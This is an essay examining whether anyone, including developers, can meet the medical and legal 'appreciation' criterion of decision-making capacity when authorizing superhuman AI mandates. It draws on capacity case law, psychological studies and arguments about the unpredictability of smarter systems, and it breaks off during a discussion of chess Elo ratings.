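# Whether anyone can meet the appreciation criterion when authorizing superhuman AI

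## The appreciation criterion and the question of superhuman AI

Decision-making capacity is the set of abilities a person needs before others must honour their decision on a given matter. Doctors assess it when a patient accepts or refuses treatment, and lawyers apply similar tests when a client signs a power of attorney. One of these abilities is appreciation, which means grasping how the facts and the consequences of a choice apply to one's own situation. A patient who lacks it may understand everything the surgeon says and still be unable to make a valid decision about the operation.

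People also hand decisions to AI systems, some of which outperform the best humans at the work they take over. It is unclear whether anyone, including the engineers who built such a system, can appreciate the consequences of putting it in charge. If nobody can, it seems that either every such authorization is invalid under the medical and legal criterion, or the criterion is too strict for this use and nobody should worry about failing it.

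### The four abilities

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, the modern idea of capacity developed alongside informed consent in the second half of the twentieth century, as a reaction to the paternalism of physicians and clinical researchers. Once patients had a say in their own treatment, hospitals needed a fair way to tell who could exercise it. The most influential list of abilities comes from the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, who set out four in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues, 2016) traces the list to United States case law. A later guide for physicians, *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007), pairs each ability with questions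 to put to the patient.

- Understanding is comprehending the facts relevant to the decision, whether or not one believes they apply to oneself. The physician asks the patient to explain in their own words the condition, the proposed treatment, the alternatives, and the risks and benefits of each.
- Appreciation is grasping how those facts and consequences bear on one's own situation. The physician asks what the patient believes is wrong with their health, and what they believe will happen without treatment.
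- Reasoning is comparing the options in the light of the facts. The physician asks how the patient reached the decision and what makes one option better than another. An unusual answer is acceptable, since the test concerns the process and leaves the outcome to the patient.
- Expressing a choice is the simplest of the four. The patient has to indicate a decision by some means, and frequent reversals caused by a psychiatric or neurological condition count against them.

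The physician tests understanding by asking what the patient was told, and appreciation by asking what the patient believes. Critics have long complained, as Hermann and colleagues report, that the whole list is too cognitive and neglects emotions and values, but the list remains the usual starting point.

### A patient who plans for when her feet heal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a patient who understands her condition but does not appreciate it, because she does not really believe that she has it. Surgeons want to amputate an elderly woman's gangrenous feet because they think she may well die otherwise. She can repeat all of this back to them, but then she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed.

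A similar reported case comes from Nashville. In *State Dept. of Hum. Serv. v. Northern* (1978), the Tennessee Court of Appeals considered Mary Northern, aged 72, who had gangrene in both feet. The court put her chance of survival at 5 to 10 per cent without amputation and at about 50 per cent with it. A psychiatrist found her generally lucid and sane, but she tended to believe that her feet were black from soot or dirt, and she was certain they would heal. Two of the judges visited her in intensive care. When a judge asked whether she would rather die than lose her feet, she answered "possibly". The court held that she lacked capacity on this one subject and empowered a state commissioner to consent for her if her surgeons certified an emergency. The surgeons never operated, and she died on 1 May 1978 of a clot from the gangrenous tissue.

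The judges stressed that they would have respected her refusal if she had recognized the state of her feet and still preferred death, and the psychiatrist wrote much the same. The doctors and judges had the facts she could not take in, which one judge, concurring, described as basic facts "without which no one, whether elderly lady, doctor, or judge, would be competent".

In a contrasting case that Appelbaum uses for teaching, a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot ulcer declines amputation, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor worries that she is depressed and increasingly confused, and Appelbaum recommends a careful assessment. But if she appreciates that refusing will probably kill her, and has the other three abilities, her decision stands, because a person can appreciate a consequence and still choose it.

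### One decision at a time, yes or no

Assessors judge capacity for a particular decision at a particular time, so someone can have capacity for one matter and lack it for another. The Tennessee Court of Appeals compared Northern to a blind person who can tell the shape of a small object by handling it but not the shape of a cloud. The same rule applies in England and Wales under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, and the official *Explanatory Notes* say the test does not concern any "theoretical ability to make decisions generally".

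The Stanford entry bases its gangrene example on an article by Abernethy. *Compassion, control, and decisions about competency* (1984) questions how evaluators reached their finding of incapacity in a case of this sort. Abernethy wanted such a finding to require clear evidence that the patient could not absorb information even on emotionally neutral subjects, and could not make ordinary decisions unrelated to the crisis. No head of an AI laboratory would be found incapable by that standard, since such a person plainly manages other decisions. But almost everyone in the field now accepts that competence is relative to the decision, so someone who is competent to run a company may be unable to appreciate one particular thing the company is about to do.

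People have the four abilities to varying degrees, but an assessor must judge them either competent or not. Somebody must have the final say over the treatment, and according to the Stanford entry, nobody can "sort of" have authority over a decision. The threshold is a matter of judgement, and assessors' verdicts do not always follow from the four abilities. *Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability*, a study of Dutch cases from 2012 to 2016, includes a patient who was judged competent even though her physician stated that she did not have all four abilities.

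English statute also requires a court to presume that an adult has capacity unless someone proves otherwise on the balance of probabilities, and an unwise decision is not enough to prove incapacity. This presumption matters a great deal in practice, because most people sign consent forms without anyone testing whether they appreciate what the forms say. Appelbaum would find only the very lowest performers incompetent. He cites a study of 302 medical inpatients with acute conditions, which estimated that as many as 48 per cent were incompetent to consent. The clinical team had noticed only about a quarter of them.

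In English law, an inability to decide counts as a lack of capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain causes it. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* quotes Grisso and Appelbaum's account of failed appreciation, which likewise concerns people with "cognitive deficits or emotional states" that stop them accepting what is relevant to them. A healthy executive who cannot foresee what a superhuman AI will do has no such impairment, so he has capacity under the statute. Anyone who applies the criterion to AI therefore keeps the test of ability but drops the requirement of an impairment, and part of the dispute is whether that is legitimate.

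### What a mandate to a superhuman system is

A mandate is the task and authority that a person or body, called the principal, gives to an AI system, together with their limits and duration. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe delegation similarly in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, as allocating a task and transferring authority, responsibility and accountability with it, within clear boundaries.

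Superhuman AI is a system that outperforms the best humans at the tasks its mandate covers. The term is relative to the mandate, much as capacity is relative to the decision. The first famous cases were systems that could each play only one board game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players alive, in 2016.

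The authority people give software has grown separately from its capability. By February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues were describing agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf) that act as personal assistants and automate company workflows. In ride-hailing and logistics, software already assigns jobs to human workers, sets their performance targets and enforces rules of conduct. Human supervisors used to do this work, and the software did not have to surpass the best of them before companies gave it the job. Tomašev and colleagues also judge that current agents severely lack the capacity for moral decisions. A system's authority is therefore a poor guide to its capability, and the question about appreciation becomes pressing when a system has both broad authority and superhuman ability.

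The mandates people might give an AI system vary widely. In the mildest of three examples, a person lets a system file, flag and discard their mail for one week, but not send any. In the second, the trustees of a pension fund authorize a system to manage the investments for ten years and to cast the votes attached to the fund's shares, which help decide who sits on company boards and which mergers go through. In the third, the management of an AI laboratory authorizes a system to direct work on the laboratory's next AI system, choosing the experiments, allocating computing power and deciding what the new system will learn to do.

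Tomašev and colleagues note that delegated tasks differ in, among other things, how long they take, how reversible they are, how severe a failure would be and how hard the result is to check. The three mandates compare roughly as follows.

| | One person's mail | Pension fund and votes | Next AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | One week | Ten years | Until the new system is finished |
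| Undoing it | Easy while the discarded letters are still in the bin | Possible for a share purchase, very hard for a completed merger | Doubtful once others have copies of the new system |
| Checking the result | Read the letters | Returns are easy to measure, the effects of votes are not | Requires judging research that the best humans could not have done |
| People who bear a failure | The person and a few correspondents | Fund members, and the staff of the companies concerned | Potentially everyone |

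Each mandate also has downstream effects, meaning consequences beyond the result the principal asked for, including effects on the principal's later power to decide. After ten years, the pension fund may employ nobody who still knows how to run it. The laboratory's managers may no longer be able to follow the reasons behind their own product, and will probably want the system's help in deciding what to do about that. Some researchers call the slow, society-wide version of this "gradual disempowerment". With the mail, the comparable effect is slight, since the principal may only get out of the habit of looking at it.

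### The argument and its rival

The worry can take the form of a short argument.

1. An authorization is valid only if the principal appreciates what they are authorizing.
2. Appreciating a mandate requires grasping its downstream effects.
3. Nobody can grasp the downstream effects of a mandate given to a system more capable than they are.
4. So no authorization of such a system is valid.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, so anyone who finds it absurd has to say which premise is false.

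The law on consent and on delegation between humans solidly supports the first premise. A patient without capacity cannot give valid consent, and a physician who relies on such consent risks a claim of having treated without consent. In England and Wales, a person can create a lasting power of attorney, which lets someone else decide on their behalf, only if they have the capacity to do so when they sign; otherwise the document confers no authority. Ontario's *Substitute Decisions Act, 1992* is even closer to the case of AI. To give someone a continuing power of attorney over property, a person must appreciate that the property may lose value unless the attorney manages it prudently, and that the attorney could misuse the authority. These rules apply less directly to the larger mandates, because they all concern people making decisions about their own bodies or money, whereas pension trustees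 make decisions about other people's money.

The Ontario test also gives some reason to doubt the second premise. The signer must appreciate that things could go badly, and must know that the attorney has to account for his actions and that a capable person can revoke the power. The signer does not have to foresee which shares the attorney will buy. How much a principal must grasp depends on what appreciation is, and people have taken it to mean accepting that the facts apply to oneself, foreseeing the reasonably foreseeable consequences, or imagining living with each outcome. The second premise looks far stronger on some of these readings than on others.

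The third premise is a sweeping factual claim. It covers developers and specialists as well as the public, so one engineer who grasped the downstream effects of one such mandate would refute it. Tomašev and colleagues hold that sound delegation to a machine depends on the operator having an accurate model of how the system performs, or access to that information in a form a human can interpret. This is a weaker requirement than knowing how a fund's votes will have changed an industry after ten years. An operator could meet it and still fail to grasp those long-term effects, as the third premise claims.

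The same considerations can also be used against the criterion. If everyone fails a test of capacity, it is natural to suspect the test, because it is meant to distinguish people who can decide from people who cannot. When the Tennessee judges found Northern incapable, they passed her decision to a commissioner who could recognize the condition of her feet. If no human meets the appreciation criterion for a given mandate, there is no such commissioner. Theorists of capacity already accept an inclusivity constraint, by which any account must find most ordinary adults capable most of the time. A defender of superhuman mandates can accept that nobody grasps the downstream effects and conclude that valid authorization never required grasping them, which means giving up the first premise or the second.

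The dispute would remain even if every system did exactly what its principals intended. The pension fund could earn its return and cast each vote as the trustees would have wished, yet the trustees could still have changed who controls an industry, or lost their own ability to run the fund, without deciding to do either. The members would have to live with the result.

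## What appreciation demands: three readings

People who write about capacity use "appreciation" in three senses. On the belief reading, a person appreciates a decision if they accept, without distorted belief, that the relevant facts apply to them. On the foreseeability reading, they must be able to grasp the decision's reasonably foreseeable consequences. On the imaginative reading, they must grasp what it would be like to live with each outcome. Someone can meet the criterion on one reading and fail it on another, especially when nobody knows much about the consequences.

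The ten-year pension mandate shows the difference well. Suppose that advisers tell the trustees four things before they sign:

1. The system has invested better than the best human managers.
2. It will cast the fund's votes, and some of those votes will decide mergers.
3. The fund's own investment staff will leave or lose their skills, so taking the work back will get harder every year.
4. Nobody, including the developer, can say which companies the system will favour in year ten, or what its votes will have done to their industries by then.

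Every trustee can explain all four points in their own words, so they all have understanding. Whether they also have appreciation depends on which of the three readings is used.

### The belief reading

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the belief reading as the most minimal interpretation of appreciation, and many theorists require nothing more. It still excludes some patients, such as those whose delusions make them disbelieve everything their doctors tell them. But disbelief alone is not a failure of appreciation. A Christian Scientist who is sure that only prayer can heal her also rejects what her doctors say, and clinicians have to distinguish her from a delusional patient.

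On Grisso and Appelbaum's account, a person fails on the belief reading when they have a seriously distorted belief, impaired thought or feeling causes it, and the belief matters to the decision. A man who believes he is Napoleon, but accepts that he has pneumonia and that antibiotics will probably cure it, can consent to the antibiotics.

A trustee in a manic episode who is certain that the system was built for him personally and cannot lose money meets all three conditions. A trustee who says "I have no idea what this will have done to the shipping industry by year ten" meets none, because she has accepted the advisers' fourth point, her belief fits the evidence, and no impairment caused it. On this reading, ordinary ignorance of the future is therefore not a failure of appreciation, and the argument against such mandates is wrong in its second premise, that appreciating a mandate requires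 grasping its downstream effects.

A person who is too certain about the future is closer to failing the appreciation criterion than one who doesn't know what will happen. The review *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes work by the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern on patients whose emotional state makes them so sure of what is coming that they cannot take in the risks or benefits of treatment. They may seem to deliberate, but no evidence changes their minds. Halpern's standard requires a person's thinking about the alternatives to respond to evidence. Trustees can meet it without knowing which alternative will come about.

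The complacent trustee is a harder case. He has heard the third point but does not believe it, because in his experience a board can always hire new staff. His belief is probably false and certainly matters to the decision, but Grisso and Appelbaum's account requires an impairment for failure, and he is healthy, so he passes. A critic who wants to apply the criterion to healthy executives must drop that requirement. The trustee then fails, but his colleague who takes the warning seriously still passes. Everyone would fail only if everyone shared the trustee's illusion, and an illusion shared by a whole society would look a lot like the cultural beliefs that clinicians already exempt.

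### How psychologists measured it

*The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 1995) is the best-known attempt to measure appreciation in this sense. It tested six groups of people in Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Missouri. Three were groups of hospital patients: 75 with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, 92 with major depression, and 82 with ischemic heart disease (the study's "angina group"). The other three were made up of people from the same areas who had never been hospitalized for a mental or heart disorder, each person matched to one patient by age, sex, race, education and occupation.

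The researchers used three instruments:

- *Understanding Treatment Disclosures* measured understanding. Participants heard about a disorder and its treatments, and then had to paraphrase or recognize what they had heard.
- *Perceptions of Disorder* measured appreciation. Patients rated how far they agreed with statements about their own disorder and about whether treatment might help them.
- *Thinking Rationally About Treatment* measured reasoning. Participants recommended a treatment for a fictional patient and explained why, and then solved some short problems involving comparisons and probabilities.

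The appreciation instrument has two parts, each scored from 0 to 6. Patients score low on the first only if they deny symptoms their doctors have documented. They score low on the second only if they rigidly believe that treatment cannot help. If a patient says that treatment is useless, the interviewer asks a hypothetical question that removes the patient's reason for saying so, to see whether the patient still believes it.

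Grisso and Appelbaum set the cut-offs for impaired understanding and reasoning so that fewer than 5 per cent of any community group would fall below them. They couldn't do this for appreciation because the community groups had no disorder to acknowledge and so were never given that instrument. They counted a patient's appreciation as impaired only if the patient scored 0 on acknowledging the disorder, or 2 or less on acknowledging that treatment might help. They call this "extremely conservative". The share of each group that counted as impaired was as follows:

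| | Schizophrenia | Depression | Angina | Community groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | 28.0% | 5.4% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| Appreciation | 22.6% | 11.9% | 2.4% | Not tested |
| Reasoning | 24.0% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

These figures probably understate the problem among patients, since doctors kept some of the most disturbed ones out of the study. They don't establish legal incompetence, which depends on the details of each case. Many more patients would have failed if the cut-off score had been higher, since about 35 per cent of those with schizophrenia scored 3 or less on acknowledging their disorder. The patients' reasons for rejecting treatment fit the three conditions well. Those with schizophrenia most often believed that the treatment was meant to harm them, while those with depression most often thought they were too sick for anything to help.

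In both psychiatric groups, appreciation scores did not correlate significantly with verbal ability or symptom severity. The review of depression concludes that depression mainly impairs appreciation, but that researchers still have trouble measuring it.

The study cannot show how many ordinary adults lack appreciation, because an interviewer can only score a patient's beliefs against something already established, such as a symptom in the medical record. This limit is also relevant to AI. Someone could write a similar questionnaire for the pension trustees about the advisers' first three points, and some trustees might do badly on it. But nobody could write one about year ten, because there is no record to check the answers against.

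### The foreseeability reading and the *Starson* case

Ontario's *Health Care Consent Act, 1996* contains the foreseeability reading. Under the Act, a person can decide about a treatment if they can understand the relevant information and "appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision or lack of decision". The leading case on these words is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Starson v. Swayze* (2003).

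Scott Starson had no formal training in physics, but he had published in the field, including a paper with a Stanford professor who reportedly described his thinking as ten years ahead of its time. Since 1985 he had also spent long periods in psychiatric hospitals, usually with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. After making death threats, he was found not criminally responsible and was ordered detained in hospital for twelve months. During that detention, his psychiatrists proposed antipsychotic drugs, mood stabilizers and other medication. He refused. Earlier drugs had dulled his thinking and stopped his scientific work, and he said their normalizing effect "would be worse than death for me".

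In January 1999, Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board found him incapable of making the decision. The Board thought he denied his disorder almost totally and did not appreciate what the drugs might do for him or what was likely to happen without them. A judge overturned this finding, the Ontario Court of Appeal agreed with her, and the Supreme Court upheld the result six to three.

Justice Major, writing for the majority, held that the Act requires only the ability to appreciate consequences, and that a patient need not actually appreciate them. An assessor first checks whether the patient appreciates the nature and purpose of the treatment, its foreseeable benefits and risks, the alternatives, and what to expect without it. A patient who appreciates these things has the ability. If he does not, the assessor has to find out why, since the doctor may have explained it badly. Only a mental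 disorder that prevents the patient from appreciating the consequences justifies a finding of incapacity. The majority held that the Board had never looked into the reasons.

Chief Justice McLachlin and two colleagues dissented, but she agreed with the majority that the test concerns ability, and that a patient does not lack capacity just because he lacks information or disagrees with a diagnosis. The judges differed on the evidence and on whether the Board had let its own view of Starson's best interests decide the case.

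Much of the disagreement over the evidence concerned how much weight to give uncertain consequences. One psychiatrist had testified that it was "unclear" whether treatment would restore normal functioning, and the other that only about 60 per cent of patients respond well to new treatment with such drugs. The majority did not think this showed that the drugs were likely to help Starson. The Board had also expected treatment to improve his chances of release, which the majority called entirely speculative. The majority found little evidence of a risk that he would get worse, and pointed out that nobody at the hearing had asked him whether he understood that risk. McLachlin thought a reasonable prospect of improvement was enough. In her view, the doctors did not have to guarantee a cure, and the Board could ask whether Starson was able to appreciate "the possible benefits".

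The trustees can use the majority's list almost unchanged. They have to appreciate what the mandate is for, what they can foresee gaining or losing by it, what else they could do (such as keeping their human managers or buying an index fund), and what would happen if they did nothing. A board that takes ordinary care could meet this standard.

The distinction between ability and actual appreciation helps the trustees less than it might seem to. A patient whose doctor explained the treatment badly would appreciate the consequences after a better explanation, so he has the ability. Similarly, the trustees may know nothing about year ten only because nobody has the information to give them. But perhaps no human could follow the explanation even if someone supplied it. In that case they lack the ability, and they would pass under the majority's rule only because a mental disorder is not the cause.

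### The less anyone can foresee, the less the test requires

A principal passes the test if they can appreciate all the "reasonably foreseeable" consequences of a mandate. Consequences that people cannot reasonably foresee do not count, however serious they are. The test therefore becomes easier to pass as people's foresight gets worse, and if people could reasonably foresee no consequences at all, everyone would pass.

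For the first year of the pension mandate, F is fairly large and includes the fees, a range of likely returns, and the votes due on mergers already announced. By year ten it has shrunk to a few generalities. Oddly, the test is also most demanding where the stakes are lowest. Someone who lets a system sort their mail for a week can foresee nearly everything that could happen, and so has to appreciate nearly everything. The test requires very little of managers who put a system in charge of building the next AI system, because they can foresee very little.

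This limit makes sense in medicine. It would be unfair for patients to lose the right to refuse treatment because they failed to see something their doctors could not see either. In *Starson*, the limit protected a man from losing control over his own body based on speculation about a future hearing. But Starson was refusing drugs for himself, and he would have to live with the result. If the pension trustees meet the criterion because nobody could foresee what the votes would do, the fund's members and the employees of the merged companies have to live with the result.

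F is never quite empty, though, since people can foresee that a mandate will have effects they cannot specify. The Supreme Court of Canada treated something similar as an ordinary thing for a patient to appreciate. The majority quoted an earlier Ontario judgment saying that antipsychotic drugs carry "significant, and often unpredictable" risks, and held that Starson clearly appreciated their extent. By the same logic, trustees must appreciate the advisers' fourth point, and a board that treated it as a formality could fail the criterion. This requirement is real, but it demands little for a decision that transfers ten years of votes.

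F also depends on whose foresight counts. If the standard is a reasonable trustee, or even the best-informed specialist, some human can foresee each thing in F, and it is hard to see how everyone could fail the criterion. Perhaps no single person could foresee everything in a list pooled from actuaries, competition lawyers and engineers, but the test is about ability, and most of those people could probably follow one another's explanations.

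Universal failure is a serious possibility only if F includes what the AI system itself can foresee. A system that predicted the effects of mergers much better than people do might foresee consequences that no trustee could follow. F would then grow with the system's capability, and every human might fall short. Neither the Ontario statute nor *Starson* supports this version of the standard, since both concern patients and their human doctors. A critic who argues that everyone fails the foreseeability reading would have to defend this version on other grounds.

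### English courts use the idea without the word

The Mental Capacity Act does not contain the word "appreciation". Its drafters left the word out on purpose because they expected complications, according to *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2021). Under the Act, a person lacks capacity if an impairment makes them unable to do any one of the following: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or another, so the Act has the same odd effect as Ontario's test when foresight is poor.

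Kane and colleagues studied how judges apply these terms. They collected every published judgment they could find that gave reasons for finding a person capable or incapable, 131 in all, from the Court of Protection (the specialist court for such cases) and from appeals against its decisions. They extracted 1,416 passages of reasoning and sorted them into nine categories. One was the ability to appreciate, which they defined as being able to apply information, including the consequences of the decision, to oneself.

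Appreciation was the largest category, with 41 per cent of the passages, followed by the ability to grasp information or concepts, with 20 per cent. Some passages on appreciation concerned delusions, and others patients who had no insight into their illness or need for care. The largest of the three subgroups, with 247 passages, involved neither. In one of these passages, a judge wrote that a person did not "begin to appreciate", despite overwhelming evidence, that someone else would never look after them.

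The 41 per cent depends partly on how the researchers defined appreciation, since a passage could qualify without using the word. When two of the researchers independently coded the same sample, their agreement was substantial but far from perfect (a kappa of 0.63, where 1 would be complete agreement). Published judgments also tend to be the hard cases. Still, appreciation leads the other categories by so much that a somewhat different definition would probably not have changed the main result.

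The judges did not consistently tie appreciation to one part of the statute. They attached it to "understand" in 195 passages and to "use or weigh" in 167, and often to neither. In *Broad concepts and messy realities*, Kim, Kane and colleagues (2021) propose keeping "understand" for the purely intellectual grasp of information and putting appreciation under "use or weigh". They also argue that Parliament's advisers never meant to exclude the concept. The Law Commission, whose 1995 report led to the Act, had quoted a judge's remark that some people can understand information but their disability prevents them from believing it. This is essentially the belief reading, including its requirement of an impairment.

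One of the smaller categories, with 113 passages (8 per cent), goes beyond that. The reason in these passages concerned an ability to imagine or think abstractly about options that were not present or familiar. Kim and colleagues give the example of a person with a learning disability who comprehends that she may have to move house but cannot imagine living in the new place. They suggest that visits or a trial stay could help her decide.

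### The imaginative reading

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock treat imagining an outcome as part of appreciating it. In a passage from *Deciding for Others* (1989), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require a person to appreciate how it would "feel" to live with each possible outcome, and to draw on that when making the choice. A person can therefore fail by being unable to imagine the outcome, or by imagining it vividly but not taking it into account in the decision.

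The formulation does not specify how accurate the imagining must be, which matters a great deal. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* argues that it is a promising way to measure how well people imagine a future experience. For example, someone who wants to know how it will feel to be a parent will probably try to imagine it, and researchers can later compare that prediction with what the person reports.

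*Be optimistic or be cautious?* summarizes research finding that people usually predict correctly whether an event will feel good or bad, and which emotions they will have. They are much worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. They typically overestimate both, a tendency psychologists call the impact bias. In one set of five experiments, participants overestimated the intensity of their reactions to holidays, major purchases, family visits, academic failures and dental appointments. Other researchers have found the same tendency with elections and romantic breakups. However, *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* notes that recent work has criticized the methods of some of these studies, and that the size of the error varies with the person and the situation.

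*Using emotion to guide decisions* gives a more favourable picture. In its first study, medical students ranking hospital training programmes predicted how they would feel, and the researchers followed them up several months later. The students who had predicted the intensity of their feelings more accurately were more satisfied with their programmes. Across this and other decisions, including which college to apply to and which presidential candidate to vote for, people predicted the intensity of their feelings better than their frequency or duration. They also said they relied on intensity most. This is compatible with the impact bias, since people can overestimate intensity and still predict frequency and duration even less accurately. The findings suggest that imperfect imagining can still be useful for making a decision.

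Appreciation is weakest about duration, which matters most for long commitments. *Divergent directions of bias* gives the example of patients with kidney failure choosing between dialysis at home and in a clinic, who tend to concentrate on whether the treatment works and underestimate the inconvenience of repeating it for years. Similarly, the trustees might imagine the relief of having excellent returns and no managers to supervise, but not what it would be like in year eight to sit on a board that approves decisions none of its members can evaluate.

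Unlike the participants in these experiments, the trustees also do not know which outcome to imagine, since nobody can describe the industries of year ten to them. Someone who predicts how they will feel after a dental appointment knows roughly what a dental appointment is. The trustees would have to work out the possible outcomes first and then imagine living in each one. The decision also affects other people's lives. A member of the fund may retire on a good pension in a town whose main employer disappeared in a merger that the system voted for. Buchanan and Brock wrote about people deciding for themselves, so it is unclear whether a trustee must also imagine what that retirement would be like for the member.

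On this reading, the argument's second premise is true, because nobody can imagine living with downstream effects they cannot identify. Poor foresight makes the imaginative test harder to pass but the foreseeability test easier. If a principal has to imagine the important outcomes accurately, it is quite possible that every human would fail the test for the pension mandate, and even more likely that everyone would fail it for the mandate to build the next AI system.

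But if the standard is accuracy, most people would also fail it for many ordinary decisions, including the choice of a dialysis method. The Stanford entry argues against requiring such deep appreciation because too many people would be found incompetent. A critic of superhuman mandates gains little from this test, since nearly everyone would fail it for reasons unrelated to AI.

A weaker version avoids this problem. It requires a principal to form a rough idea of each main outcome, judge correctly whether it would be good or bad to live with, and take that judgment into account in the decision. The research suggests that most people can do this for a holiday, a job or an operation, so ordinary adults would meet the criterion for ordinary decisions. It is doubtful that anyone can do it for year ten of the pension mandate, where even whether the outcome would be good or bad has no clear answer.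 Everyone could therefore fail the criterion for a mandate whose effects nobody can describe. No one has tested people on such a mandate, so this is an inference from studies of much more familiar events.

The table below shows which of the readings make universal failure possible.

| Reading | What the principal must do | Effect of poorer foresight | Could every human fail? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
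| Belief | Accept the known facts, including the fact that much is unknown | None | Only if everyone shared a distorted belief, and on Grisso and Appelbaum's account an impairment would have to cause it |
| Foreseeability | Be able to grasp what people can reasonably foresee | The test gets easier | Hardly, unless the standard includes what the AI system can foresee |
| Imaginative, weaker version | Form a rough idea of living with each main outcome and use it in deciding | The test gets harder | Yes, when nobody can describe the main outcomes |
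| Imaginative, strict version | Imagine living with each outcome accurately | The test gets harder | Yes, but most people would also fail for many ordinary decisions |

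## What can be foreseen about a more capable system

On the weaker imaginative reading, everyone fails the criterion if nobody can describe a mandate's main outcomes. The third premise of the argument against superhuman mandates, that no one can grasp their downstream effects, implies that nobody can ever do so. Some researchers have tried to prove such claims from the nature of intelligence alone.

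### A proof that nobody can predict every action

The most direct attempt comes from a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*. He argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is short:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
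2. That person can then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the system would do.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the system.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The same argument applies to an investment mandate. If a pension trustee could predict each of the system's trades in time to place it herself, she would earn what the system earns, and the system would not be superhuman at investing.

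But the proof has two weaknesses. The system can outperform the trustee through just a few decisions she would not have predicted, so she may still predict most of its decisions. She could also run a copy of the system on the day's prices to see its next trade. She would then predict the trade perfectly without being any better at investing, which contradicts step 3. A table in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such results, marks this proof as not rigorous and includes a query about its definition of "superhuman".

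Even if the proof is sound, its conclusion is narrow. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make better-than-chance statistical predictions, much as they can predict a common physical process without following each atom. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that the proof does not rule out imperfect predictions precise enough for the purpose, and they ask how much predictability is sufficient. Appreciation can't require complete predictability, since even Ontario's test for a power of attorney does not.

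Yampolskiy also quotes two writers who think people could predict a good deal about a world with superintelligent machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that the machines' values will determine what the world looks like, so anyone who knows what their makers value can list a few likely outcomes. Michael Nielsen would at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. These predictions are too coarse to help the trustees much, but they show that people can know something about what a system will bring about even if they are less intelligent than it is.

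A proof about exact actions does not cover downstream effects, which are outcomes. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to cover outcomes too, in an essay on what they call the prediction problem. They argue that no method can predict whether a system's behaviour will lead to a certain kind of outcome, such as one in which no humans come to harm. They assume that such a method would be simpler than the system, so a sufficiently intelligent system could apply it to itself and know the result of its own deliberation before deliberating. They think this is impossible because the system can reach the result only by weighing the reasons.

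Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that the argument only rules out predicting with certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high probability, and someone can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking it over. But they suspect that probabilistic prediction will fail as well, citing the good regulator theorem from cybernetics. As they read it, anything that controls a system must have the same structure as that system, and would therefore be just as hard to predict. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem only concerns optimal regulators, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

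A result from computability theory has a similar limit. It shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program is safe to run. But as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, no such procedure can decide whether a program behaves like a calculator either, and people still build reliable calculators. None of these arguments rules out a useful forecast of what a mandate will lead to.

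### Knowing the result of a chess game without knowing the moves

People can forecast the result of a chess game very well without being able to forecast the moves. The entry *Vinge's Principle* in Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, states the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who ran into the problem when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence.

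Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers therefore could no longer predict its moves once they had made it a better player than themselves. They still knew that it would play to win, and the stronger it became, the surer they could be that it would succeed. Being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions while being fairly sure of the outcome is called Vingean uncertainty.

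A reader commenting on the Arbital entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is true in theory, but it would take far too long to be useful in a game. The principle holds for people with limited time and no machine to help them.

A thought experiment shows the difference between predicting a system's moves and predicting its results. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, such as 5 per cent to each of 20 legal moves. A second player has no skill and picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but she should expect Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose. A move she thought was bad is probably better than she realized if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if the random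 player does. Her forecasts of single moves could not give her this confidence in the result, which comes from knowing how Deep Blue chooses its moves.

The Elo system, which chess organizations use to rate players, puts a number on this confidence. If the stronger player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With equal ratings, *d* is 0 and each player can expect half a point. With a gap of 400 points, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points, it gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player can expect about nine points against an opponent rated 400 points higher, and only one point against an opponent rated 800 points higher.

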